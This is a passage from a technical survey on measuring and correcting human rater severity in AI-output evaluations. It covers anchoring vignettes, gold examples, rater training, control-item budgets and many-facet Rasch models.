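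The newer protocol also had more detailed instructions, for example on how to score a translation that is too formal or too casual. Agreement between raters averaged 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the original XSTS, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Better instructions may have reduced the need for correction. But the staff also sent batches back for rework if raters differed by two or more points on clearly more than 3% of the sentences, which probably explains some of the agreement.

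### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers had faced the same problem with people who rate themselves. If one person describes her health as "good" and another describes hers as "fair", they may differ in health or only in what they mean by "good". In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people. Respondents rate themselves and then the people in the vignettes on the same scale. Everyone rates the same vignettes, so systematic differences in those ratings should come from how people use the scale.

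One survey asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated how much say the people in a set of vignettes had in getting clean drinking water, which they lacked. In the bleakest vignette, Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the answers were corrected using the vignette ratings, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

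The simplest version of the method records only where a person's self-rating falls among her ratings of the vignettes, without fitting a shift or line. The same idea works for AI outputs. Suppose Rater A scores the weak, middling and strong anchors 2, 3 and 5, and Rater B scores them 1, 2 and 3. If A gives output X a 4, X lies between the middling and strong anchors. If B gives output Y a 3, Y is level with the strong anchor, so Y is better than X despite its lower score.

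This works even for raters with the arbitrary scales that Wang and Shah studied, but the results are coarse. Three anchors distinguish only seven positions, and all outputs better than the strongest anchor fall in the same position.

King and colleagues found that two or three well-chosen vignettes provided much of the benefit in surveys, compared with the 25 or 100 anchors needed in an AI evaluation. Surveys can use fewer because they compare countries, so the random errors of hundreds of respondents average out. In an AI evaluation, one person may score hundreds of outputs, and an error in her estimated shift affects all of them.

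### Two assumptions and how they fared

Vignettes correct self-ratings properly only if two assumptions hold. *Response consistency* means that each person uses the scale the same way for herself and for the people in the vignettes. Someone who demands more of herself than of others violates it. *Vignette equivalence* means that, apart from random error, everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the trait being measured, such as health. Respondents may still disagree about whether that level counts as "good".

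The best way to test response consistency is to compare people's answers with an objective measurement. King and colleagues did this informally with eyesight. On a standard eye chart, Chinese respondents had clearly worse vision than Slovak respondents. The two groups' uncorrected survey answers showed no detectable difference, but the corrected answers also showed worse vision in China. This is stronger evidence than agreement with spmBLEU, because an eye chart does not depend on anyone's opinion. It shows that the correction moved the comparison in the right direction, but not whether the correction was the right size.

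Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues designed a more elegant experiment in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. People first described and rated their own health. In a later interview, they rated vignettes that were actually descriptions of their own health. If response consistency holds and the descriptions are accurate, the two sets of ratings should not differ systematically.

Early tests of vignette equivalence only checked whether people put the vignettes in the expected order. This is a weak test, because two groups can agree on the order but disagree a lot about how ill each person is. A stricter test, introduced in 2011, compares the perceived distances between vignettes. If one group sees a large gap in health between two vignettes and another group sees a small one, they can't be reading the vignettes the same way.

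Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested both assumptions using health surveys of 52,388 people in ten countries and 4,528 people in the United States. The results for response consistency were encouraging, but vignette equivalence failed substantially between countries and between social classes. They concluded that these vignettes did not make health ratings comparable. For example, readers in a rich country might see a yearly visit to the doctor as sensible prevention, while readers in a poor country might see it as a sign of illness.

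*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* also tested both assumptions, using surveys of older adults in eight African and Asian countries. Both failed between countries, but vignette equivalence held within some countries. So the method seems safer among people with similar backgrounds, though they are also least likely to need it.

### What this means for anchor outputs

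Response consistency requires a rater to be as harsh on the anchors as on everything else she scores. This may fail if she recognises the anchors and takes extra care with them, or if they are short summaries and the rest of her work is long technical reports. Evaluators can check for this with a method suggested by Kapteyn and colleagues' experiment. They take outputs that she scored as ordinary work and later show them to her again among the anchors. If her scores differ systematically the second time, either she treats anchors differently or her standards have drifted. Also repeating some outputs as ordinary work would help to distinguish these two explanations.

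Vignette equivalence requires raters to see the same merits and faults in an anchor, even if they score them differently. Suppose an anchor is a fluent summary with an invented date, and its consensus value is 2. A rater who doesn't notice the date gives it a 5. The correction then lowers all her scores as if she were lenient, including those for summaries with no factual errors. Shifting her scores can't correct for her failure to check facts.

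Evaluators can adapt the test of distances to find such anchors. If raters differ only in severity, the gap between any two anchors should be the same for every rater, apart from random error. If they also stretch or compress the scale, the gaps may differ, but the ratio of one gap to another should stay the same. Checking this ratio requires at least three anchors. Evaluators should not use an anchor to correct anyone's scores if it repeatedly fails the test, especially if it fails in the same direction for one kind of rater, such as non-experts.

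The two conditions can conflict, as *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes in a study of patients' quality of life. A detailed vignette leaves less room for different readings, but it also makes the person in it less like the patient, who may then judge that person by a different standard than they use for themselves.

Meta's calibration set involved a similar compromise. Its English sentence pairs suited vignette equivalence because all the raters could read them, but scoring them differed from the raters' real task. Anchors in Zulu would have matched the Zulu raters' real task, but the Hindi raters could not have scored them. Each set of WMT's shared translations covered a single language pair, which avoided this conflict but meant the set could not put raters of different languages on one scale.

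## Can gold examples teach raters a common scale?

Anchor items let an analyst adjust scores after raters have given them. Gold examples, items with an agreed score or answer, can also change how people rate, or determine who rates.

Evaluators use gold examples in three ways. In training, raters score an example, then see the agreed score and the reasons for it. In an entrance test, candidates score examples without help, and the evaluator admits those whose scores are close enough to the agreed ones. During the work, evaluators hide examples among the ordinary outputs to catch raters who have become careless or whose standards have drifted.

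An example that is useful for training raters may be useless for screening them, and vice versa. Suppose experts argued over whether a summary deserved a 5 or a 6 before settling on a 5. The summary is good training material because rubrics like the one in the OpenAI data don't explain what separates the two scores. In an entrance test, though, it would exclude people for agreeing with the expert who wanted a 6. A summary of the wrong article is a fair test of attention, but it doesn't help raters learn the difference between a 5 and a 6.

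### What a damaged translation can check

WMT's hidden checks included translations that the organisers had damaged by replacing a run of words with an equally long run taken at random from the human translations in the test set. The inserted words are usually fluent, so a rater has to read the whole sentence to be sure something is wrong. An attentive rater should score the damaged version below the intact one.

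In Knowles and Lo's data, most raters put damaged sentences near zero, well below ordinary bad machine translation. The check can therefore catch inattentive raters, but it provides almost no information about how raters use the scale. A rater who gave every damaged sentence 0 and every real translation between 83 and 87, the range that WMT's most extreme rater used, would pass every check, and so would a colleague who spread the same translations from 20 to 100.

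The damage can also affect the scores of nearby intact sentences. WMT's control documents contained both damaged and intact sentences, so raters scored the intact ones twice, once in the original document and once in the control version. Across 8,924 pairs of scores, intact sentences that followed a damaged one scored an average of 1.9 points lower in the control version. Those that came before any damage scored 0.26 points higher. The effect was absent for English–Japanese and in the 2021 data, but Knowles and Lo still recommend leaving these repeated scores out of the systems' averages.

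A check on scale use needs items of ordinary quality, and enough of them. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions, used a crowdsourcing platform that required workers to answer at least 70% of its hidden questions correctly. On a ten-question test with that threshold, a worker whose long-run accuracy is 60% still passes 38% of the time, and one whose accuracy is 80% fails 12% of the time.

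### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists who study how managers rate employees have tested rater training for decades. One early approach, rater error training, warns raters about leniency, halo and similar habits. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reviews evidence that it reduces these habits but can make ratings less accurate. Accuracy probably falls because some high scores are deserved, and a rater who is afraid of seeming lenient may mark down good work. A rater who is afraid of halo may also invent differences between criteria.

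Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, teaches raters a shared standard. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues describe a 45-minute version in *Beyond rating accuracy*. The trainer reads out the definition of each criterion and discusses examples of behaviour at different levels. The trainees then watch a video of someone who does well on some criteria and badly on others, and rate the performance. They discuss everyone's ratings on a whiteboard, and the trainer explains what score the person should have received on each criterion and why.

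Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that this kind of training makes raters more accurate. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) estimated an improvement of 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included more than four times as many studies and estimated 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the newer estimate means the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

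Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and those of experts, was among the accuracy measures that improved most. This shows that training helps people rank performances more like experts, which z-scores and anchor shifts cannot do. But a rater who is one point too harsh on everything can still have a perfect correlation, so the result is not evidence that training removes severity, and evaluators should still measure severity afterwards.

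Gorman and colleagues combined four experiments with 471 students and found that training helped most with identifying poor performance. This is a little discouraging for evaluators who need to distinguish good outputs from very good ones.

Some trials found no benefit. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, although a trial this small could easily miss a moderate one.

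Raters may not need group discussion to learn a common scale. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay raters to a class or to self-paced training with individual meetings with a trainer. The two groups were equally accurate on 50 test essays, although he had expected the class to work better. He had no untrained group, so the experiment can't show how much either method helped. The result is still encouraging for AI developers whose raters work from home.

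### Training people to judge AI text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested much shorter training in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. Crowd workers read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had written each one. Without training, they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers then tried three kinds of training, with 130 new people for each combination of training and genre:

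| Training | What people did first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Read which features help (such as repetition) and which mislead (such as spelling) | 52% |
| Examples | Judged three practice texts, then saw the answers with explanations | 55% |
| Comparison | Picked the machine's text from each of three pairs, then saw the answers with explanations | 53% |

Only the examples produced a significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for any single genre. Agreement between raters never rose above 0.11, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the three examples did not give raters a common standard. They did change what raters paid attention to. The share of raters' stated reasons that concerned content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share that concerned form, such as grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

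More feedback seems to help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people judged whether texts were by human writers or GPT-4o, a later model. Those who saw the right answer after every text became significantly more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy.

Choosing experienced raters may help an evaluator more than giving a short lesson to whoever is available. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired people who often write with language models and gave them no training. When five of these people judged whether articles were AI-written, their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300.

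However, all three experiments concern authorship, where every text has a correct answer, while questions of quality often have none. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes annotators who spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions. Their agreement was still too low for the labels to be reliable training data. This may be partly because they were not native speakers of English, but several labels were also plausible for the same passage. When annotators disagree for that second reason, further training can raise agreement only by teaching everyone the same arbitrary choice.

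### How recent benchmarks train their graders

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly thorough procedure in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*. Their benchmark tests whether language models that offer mental-health support leave users to think and decide for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote 20 criteria and set the gold scores. Seven reviewers from graduate programmes scored a calibration set independently, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then scored independently again.

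The reviewers whom Badawi and colleagues retained matched the gold scores 78.8% of the time, though on six of the criteria neighbouring scores could count as a match. A match rate doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the remaining fifth of a reviewer's scores are all one point too low, her average is 0.2 points too low. Another reviewer with the same match rate may have errors that cancel out. Evaluators who already have gold scores can easily also report each rater's average deviation from them.

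*ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, uses disagreements to improve the guideline as well as the raters. Two people independently label a pilot set, and the team revises the guideline wherever their labels differ, repeating the process until agreement is stable. In the main round, domain experts settle any remaining disagreements.

Two people who have discussed dozens of cases may agree because of those conversations rather than because the guideline is clear. The ShiJianBench team therefore gave the finished guideline to two more annotators. Their agreement on 30 episodes was 0.90 for one criterion and 0.78 for the other. The original pair had reached 0.75 and 0.71.

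*Thomson* (2026), a paper on developing frontier models, gives similar advice for collecting the expert labels that developers use to test language-model judges. Experts should label items independently before discussing them, and after the main round they should reconcile only selected cases. If they talk first, agreement may only mean that junior experts deferred to a senior one.

### How many control items to give each rater

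Hidden gold examples, also called control items, take up time that raters could spend on new outputs. In 2013 Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. They used the additive model, but in terms of each rater's bias, the opposite of severity. The analyst estimates each rater's bias from *k* control items, subtracts it from that rater's other scores, and averages the corrected scores of the *r* raters who scored each new item. The expected squared error for a new item is then:

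(σ²/*r*) × (1 + 1/*k*)

σ² is the variance of the random error. The 1/*k* term comes from uncertainty about the raters' biases, and it shrinks as control items are added. But if each rater has time for only ℓ items, more control items leave fewer scores for new ones, so *r*, which is proportional to ℓ − *k*, falls. The best compromise is roughly *k* = √ℓ.

For raters who score 100 items each, the formula gives these results:

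| Control items | New items | Squared error relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 96 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 91 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 75 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.67 |

The exact number matters little, because anything from 4 to 25 control items comes within 14% of the minimum. The recommended share of control items falls as raters do more work, from about 10% of 100 items to 1% of 10,000. If raters differ in consistency as well as bias, the analyst has more to estimate, and the rule becomes roughly √(3ℓ), or about 17 items in 100.

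The square-root rule minimises the error in individual items' scores, but most AI evaluations compare the average scores of whole systems. If one rater scores a system alone, the error in her estimated bias does not average out. The squared error of the system's average is then σ²/(ℓ − *k*) + σ²/*k*, which is smallest when half of her items are control items. With 9 control items out of 100, it is about three times that minimum. If every rater instead scores all the systems equally often, rater severity cancels out and the comparison needs no control items.

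Analysts can also estimate all the biases and item values together, using the overlap between raters. If the model is right, this takes only about ℓ/√*n* control items per rater, where *n* is the number of new items. But when Liu and colleagues simulated biased raters and analysed the data with a model that assumed no bias, the joint method needed almost half of each rater's items to be controls and was still less accurate than the two-step method.

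They also tested their rules on real data, including 155 students' guesses at the prices of household goods. The students tended to guess too low. The control items could reveal this shared bias because their actual prices were known, while comparing the students with one another could not. Gold scores for AI outputs are less reliable for detecting shared bias because they come from experts who may share a bias themselves.

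Control items also become less useful with reuse and over time. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that when the pool is small, workers see the same items repeatedly and flag them. The platform in the *SemStyle* project never showed anyone the same gold question twice, so the number of gold questions limited how much work each person could do. If a rater's severity drifts, her results on control items in March are a poor guide to her scores in June.

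### Whose taste the gold scores teach

If the people who set the gold scores like short answers, a rater who values thoroughness may fail the entrance test or learn to hide her opinion. The remaining raters will agree more closely, but this is no evidence that short answers are better. Correcting scores afterwards is less drastic than training, which can remove a disagreement before anyone records it. Correction keeps the original scores, so an analyst can still see that raters ranked the outputs differently.

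Experts disagree too. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three communication experts provided 1,050 annotations each. They mostly agreed, but the paper treats their disagreements as reasonable and concludes that expert annotations are not ground truth. It therefore uses the experts' level of agreement as the benchmark for language models. Entrance tests could do the same, since it makes little sense to require candidates to match the gold scores more closely than the experts matched each other.

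Evaluators can allow for this by making the agreed score a range. If three experts independently gave a summary 4, 5 and 5, a candidate could pass with a 4 or a 5. But a range can hide severity, because a rater who always chooses the lowest acceptable score passes every item, so evaluators should also check her average.

Gold scores can also come with reasons, which help to separate errors from taste. A rater can check whether a date is invented, but she may reasonably disagree that an ending feels flat. Evaluators can revise gold scores, too. The *SemStyle* researchers changed or removed questions that workers consistently got wrong, and some workers successfully challenged the official answer. Still, a common wrong answer doesn't always mean the gold score is wrong. If most raters overlook an invented date, the evaluator should keep the low score and train the raters.

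These remedies work better for training than for exclusion. Knowles and Lo warn that selecting raters for agreement could remove valid differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects. It seems safest to exclude raters only for missing errors that anyone can verify, and to use debatable examples for practice and discussion. Even this approach requires experts who can recognise the errors, which is a problem for kinds of output on which experts have no consensus.

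## How do statistical models separate a harsh rater from a poor output?

An anchor shift measures a rater's severity only on the anchor items. A statistical model can instead estimate every rater's severity and every output's quality together, using any output that two people scored. The most popular is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects scores, such as the output, the criterion or the rater. Linacre's model extends one for right and wrong answers that Georg Rasch published in 1960.

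### From points to odds

In Rasch's original model, the logarithm of the odds that a person answers a question correctly equals the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre's version replaces right and wrong with neighbouring scores on a rating scale, and adds the rater:

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold k

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an output the score *k* on one criterion, and P(k − 1) is the probability that she gives it *k* − 1. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score. The logarithm of these odds is in logits, as is every term on the right side of the equation.

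Quality is how good the output is. Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a criterion. If most summaries score well on coherence but few do on coverage, coverage has the higher difficulty. A rater's severity lowers the odds of the higher score on everything they score. Threshold *k* is the extra difficulty of the step from a score of *k* − 1 to *k*. If the top score means "flawless", the last step probably has a high threshold.

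Suppose an output has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. For a rater of severity 0, the right-hand side is 1, so the odds of the higher score are *e*¹, or about 2.72 to 1. If she gives one of the two scores, the probability that it is the higher one is 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. This probability falls to 0.50 for a rater of severity 1 and 0.27 for a rater of severity 2.

In the additive model, a harsh rater takes the same number of points off every output. In the Rasch model, she takes off the same number of logits, and the effect in points depends on where the output lies on the scale. The table shows the average scores that two raters would give on a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5:

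| Quality of the output | Rater of severity 0 | Rater of severity 1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 3.87 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 4.92 | 4.79 | 0.13 |

The difference shrinks near the top because neither rater can give more than a 5. Meta's moderated correction used a special formula to keep corrected scores on the scale, but this model keeps them there without one. Analysts can convert an estimated quality back into a "fair score", the score that a rater of average severity would give on average.

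### Raters who stay in the middle

The basic model gives all raters the same thresholds, so it can't describe a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. A common variant gives each rater separate thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this variant for ratings of AI outputs.

Suppose a second rater of severity 0 has thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, twice as far apart as those in the example. The first rater gives an output of quality 2 a 5 with probability 0.57, but the second does so with probability only 0.21. For an output of quality −2, the raters give a 1 with these same probabilities. The second rater tends to score good outputs lower and bad outputs higher than the first does, and no single severity value could describe that difference.

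Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish summarise this habit with the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. A large value means she stays in the middle of the scale, although one sentence in their paper says the opposite. But the standard deviation doesn't show which scores a rater prefers. In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, Uto and Ueno analysed the scores that students gave each other's essays. One student overused 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, and another overused only 4. The individual thresholds show these habits, because a wide gap between two neighbouring thresholds makes the score between them more likely.

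Estimating separate thresholds for each rater takes a lot of data. On a seven-point scale, they add five free values per rater, or 75 for a pool of 15, compared with five for the whole pool in the basic model. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* recommends at least ten observations of each score. With separate thresholds, it seems sensible to want that many from each rater, but someone who almost never gives a 1 or a 2 will not supply them. Still, Wind and Jones (2019) could detect rater effects in all three kinds of incomplete design they tested in *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, though some indicators were more sensitive than others.

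### How the fitting works

The analyst knows who gave which score to which output on which criterion, but doesn't know any of the values on the right-hand side of the equation. Facets, Linacre's program for fitting the model, starts with rough guesses for these values and uses them to predict the total points each rater gave. If it predicts 210 points for a rater who actually gave 190, it raises her severity, which lowers the prediction. It adjusts the qualities, difficulties and thresholds in a similar way and repeats the process until the predicted and actual totals match, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes.

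Unlike z-scores, the model accounts for the quality of the outputs each rater scored. If a rater scored mostly strong outputs, the model predicts a high total for her, so her high average doesn't count as leniency. The analyst also doesn't have to fill in scores for outputs the rater never saw.

As in the additive model, the scores determine only differences in quality and severity, so the analyst must choose a zero point. Some analysts set the average severity to 0, and others set one rater's severity to 0 and measure everyone else's relative to it. Similar rules fix the zero for criteria and thresholds. In a later round, the analyst can hold the anchor items' qualities at their old values and estimate everything else, which puts the new estimates on the old scale.

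An output that got the top score from every rater on every criterion has no finite quality estimate, because the predicted total only approaches the maximum as quality goes to infinity. Bayesian versions of the model give a finite estimate by assuming in advance how quality varies between outputs, but the estimate for a perfect score depends heavily on that assumption.

### Two groups with no common zero

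The main requirement is a connected design. Suppose raters A and B score one half of the outputs and raters C and D score the other half. All four also score a linking set, which is a set of anchor items that connects raters:

| | Outputs 1–50 | Outputs 51–100 | Linking set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters A and B | yes | no | yes |
| Raters C and D | no | yes | yes |

Without the last column, the two groups have no common zero point. The analyst could add one logit to both the quality of outputs 51–100 and the severity of raters C and D without changing any prediction. The linking set rules this out because it shows how much harsher C and D are.

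A program can print estimates even when the link is missing. In an example from Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, two students each received 16 points from ten ratings, and Facets reported abilities of 0.09 and −0.45 logits. The students belong to unlinked groups, so the 0.54-logit difference is arbitrary. Facets prints a warning, but the problem doesn't show up in the standard errors or fit statistics. Bayesian software can be even more misleading, because its starting assumptions produce a single answer where the data don't determine one.

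Shared raters are not always enough to compare two AI systems. Suppose the same people score both systems, but one answered only coding questions and the other only medical ones. If the statistical model has separate terms for the system and the question, it can't distinguish a weak system from hard questions, so some questions have to go to both systems.

Even a shared set of items can fail if the scores for two groups of outputs never overlap. If every rater gives one group a 1 or 2 and the other a 4 or 5, the data show which group is better but put no upper limit on the difference in logits.

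Winsteps suggests checking a design before anyone starts work, by making up scores in the planned pattern and analyzing them. If the real data are disconnected, the analyst can assume either that the tasks were equally hard or that the groups were equally able, and Winsteps advises trying both. If the two assumptions lead to different conclusions about which system is better, the data can't show which conclusion is right.

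A connected design can be very sparse. In one of Winsteps' examples, 12 judges rate 32 students who each wrote three essays. Having every judge read every essay would take 1,152 ratings. One rating per essay, or 96 in total, is enough to connect all the judges and students, though the estimates are much less precise. Each student's essays go to three different judges, so the student links those judges. This assumes that each student has the same ability on all three essays, though the essay questions can differ in difficulty. An AI evaluation could save ratings in the same way by assuming that each system has one level of quality, but this would be risky if a system is much better at some kinds of task than others.

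### How large a linking set has to be

In simulations, small linking sets often appear sufficient. *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018) found that the size of the set had little effect on estimates for the people being assessed and somewhat more on estimates of rater severity. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* (Yeates, McCray and colleagues, 2022) reports that estimates from linking sets of three, six and eight performances correlated at 0.99 or higher, but it also mentions a study in which results became steadily less consistent as the set shrank.

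Corrected estimates can correlate very highly with true quality and still be too inaccurate to compare good systems. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 logit and the correction's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is still 0.98, but an error of 0.2 logits may be larger than the difference between two good systems.

Yeates and colleagues used a stricter test on real data, comparing only the model's score adjustments. In a practical exam for 113 medical students, eight groups of examiners each assessed different students. Most examiners also scored four videos of student performances, which linked the groups. The researchers then deleted some of the video scores and repeated the analysis. The new adjustments had a median correlation with the original ones of 0.93 when three videos remained, 0.85 with two and 0.52 with one. The result with one video depended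 heavily on which video was kept, with one giving a correlation of 0.91 and another 0.36.

These figures are inflated because the smaller sets are part of the full set. When Yeates and colleagues compared adjustments from two different pairs of videos, with no video in both, the correlations were only 0.41, 0.58 and 0.62. Applied to the middle value, a standard formula for the effect of lengthening a test implies that adjustments from four videos would correlate at about 0.73 with adjustments from four new ones. So a good part of each student's adjustment depended on which videos were used.

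Larger evaluations need more links. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated linking a new test to an old one through raters and tasks that appeared in both, much as two rounds of an AI evaluation might share raters and prompts. Linacre had recommended at least five common raters and five common tasks, without giving a reason. Uto counted a link as adequate if the errors were about as small as they would be for two tests that needed no linking:

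| People assessed | Raters in the pool | Raters per performance | Common raters plus common tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | all 10 | about 3 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | about 6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 | about 12 |

Uto found that one or two more common raters or tasks were needed when about half of them changed slightly between the two tests. These numbers are minimums. They come from data simulated with the same model that was then fitted, and real raters follow the model less closely.

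The choice of items matters as well as the number. In *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) recommend a large linking set that covers the full range of scores. They also found that scores from automated scoring engines did not connect human raters adequately. Evaluators who try to save money by having a language model score everything and serve as the common rater could have the same problem, although a current model may behave differently from the engines in that study.

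Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, had all raters of an English speaking test score six benchmark recordings. Every subset of the recordings she tried provided at least a minimal connection between raters. The highest-scoring recordings produced the most stable links and the lowest-scoring ones the least stable. A minimal connection can still leave the correction imprecise. With the residual deviation of 0.8 points used earlier for anchor items, six items determine a rater's severity only to within about 0.33 points.

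Evaluators also have to decide which raters share items. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. This ring connects all the raters, but errors accumulate along it. If all links are equally reliable, the estimated difference between two raters on opposite sides is about five times as uncertain as the difference between neighbours. If everyone had scored the same two samples, every pair would have been linked about as well as neighbours in the ring.

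A ring can work well if neighbours share more items. In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) found that when two raters score every performance, standard errors are slightly smaller if each rater shares many performances with two colleagues than if each rater shares one performance with each of many colleagues. When most performances get only one score, as in the OpenAI data, they recommend having all raters score the same linking set.

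### What the extensions relax

The many-facet Rasch model makes several assumptions about raters besides a shared scale. Its main alternatives each drop a different one:

| Model | Assumption it drops | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised | All raters are equally consistent | A consistency value for each rater |
| Hierarchical | Every score is separate evidence about whoever produced the output | An ideal score for each output |
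| Dawid–Skene | Scores are ordered steps along one scale | A table of error rates for each rater |
| Dynamic | The order of scoring doesn't matter | Effects of the previous output and of position in the sequence |

**Consistency.** Uto and Ueno multiply the whole right-hand side of the equation by a consistency value for the rater and another for the task. In the worked case with a quality of 1 and a severity of 0, a rater with consistency 2 chooses the higher score with probability 0.88, and one with consistency 0.5 does so with probability 0.62. The second rater's scores depend less on quality, so the model gives them less weight when estimating quality.

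In a simulation with ten raters, Uto and Ueno replaced half of the scores from six of them with random ones. Adding consistency values to the model reduced the typical error in the estimated abilities from 0.26 to 0.18 standard deviations. When only two raters were erratic, the error fell from 0.15 to 0.13. When the raters instead overused a few scores, separate thresholds were enough and consistency values added almost nothing. More complicated models can do worse, because each estimate is based on less data.

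Uto and Ueno also instructed ten people to rate essays in particular ways. The model correctly identified those who had been told to be strict, to be lenient or to overuse certain scores. But it did not identify three people who had at most 15 seconds to read each essay as inconsistent, so a high consistency value does not prove that a rater read carefully. Perhaps hasty readers can be consistent by judging something superficial, such as length.

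Suppose 100 people score one summary by a new system. Their average is a good measure of that summary's quality but provides little information about the system's other summaries. If the model has a quality term for the system but none for the individual summary, it counts the scores as 100 independent measurements of the system. With rater errors of 1 logit, the model's standard error for the system's quality would be 0.1. If the quality of the system's summaries also varies with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the real uncertainty is about ten times as large.

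Hierarchical rater models, which Patz and colleagues introduced in 2002, have two levels. At the first level, a system's quality determines the ideal scores of its outputs, with some variation. At the second, raters report those scores with error. Uto and Ueno object that the number of ideal scores grows with the number of outputs, which makes them hard to estimate accurately.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) combines the generalised and hierarchical approaches and tests the resulting model on data from 100 people who each rated ten smells. The model allows a smell to do unusually well on one criterion, and a rater to be unusually harsh on one smell. These additions lowered WAIC, a standard measure of expected prediction error, from 11,159 to 9,660. This large improvement suggests that one severity value per rater misses a lot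 when people judge something as subjective as smell.

Some evaluations use categories with no natural order, such as types of error. For these, Dawid and Skene's 1979 model uses a table for each rater showing how likely that rater is to choose each label, given the true label. It estimates the tables and the true labels together, without gold answers.

Suppose 20% of a system's answers are unsafe, and two raters each flag 60% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones. If one rater flags an answer, the probability that it is unsafe rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and if both do, it rises to 0.9. This calculation assumes the raters make mistakes independently. If both tend to flag harmless jokes, their agreement will raise the model's estimate of the probability that the jokes are unsafe.

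The tables are flexible, but on a seven-point scale they require estimating 42 free error rates per rater, compared with one severity value in the basic Rasch model. Dawid and Skene's basic model also has no term for the quality of the system that produced the outputs, so analysts have to compare systems in a separate step.

None of these models accounts for the order in which a rater scored the outputs. In Mignemi and colleagues' dynamic version, a rater's severity can depend on the quality of the output she scored just before. If her carry-over value is 0.5 and the previous output had a quality of 2, she is on average one logit harsher on the next. In the worked case, that would lower the probability of the higher score from 0.73 to 0.50.

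The evidence for this effect is weak so far. In the smell data, the other additions improved the measure of prediction error by 1,500 points, and the dynamic terms improved it by only 14 more. Some raters had estimated carry-over values above 1, but the 95% intervals included zero. Mignemi and colleagues found clearer evidence of a practice effect. The raters' ability to distinguish between smells, relative to its average over the session, rose from about 0.86 on the first smell to 1.10 on the eighth or ninth.

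*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) lets each rater's severity change over time, which covers the gradual drift that the dynamic model leaves out. To distinguish drift that all raters share from a real change in the outputs, evaluators still need a fixed reference, such as old outputs that raters score again.

### Is misfit a fault in the data or in the model?

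When scores don't match the model's predictions, many statisticians would look for a better model. Linacre disagrees in Winsteps' explanation of the theory. He argues that the Rasch model defines what it means to measure something on a linear scale, so scores that don't fit it give "a distorted picture" of the quality being measured. He would investigate those scores rather than add terms to the model, because they may still be informative, for instance by revealing that the scoring key was wrong.

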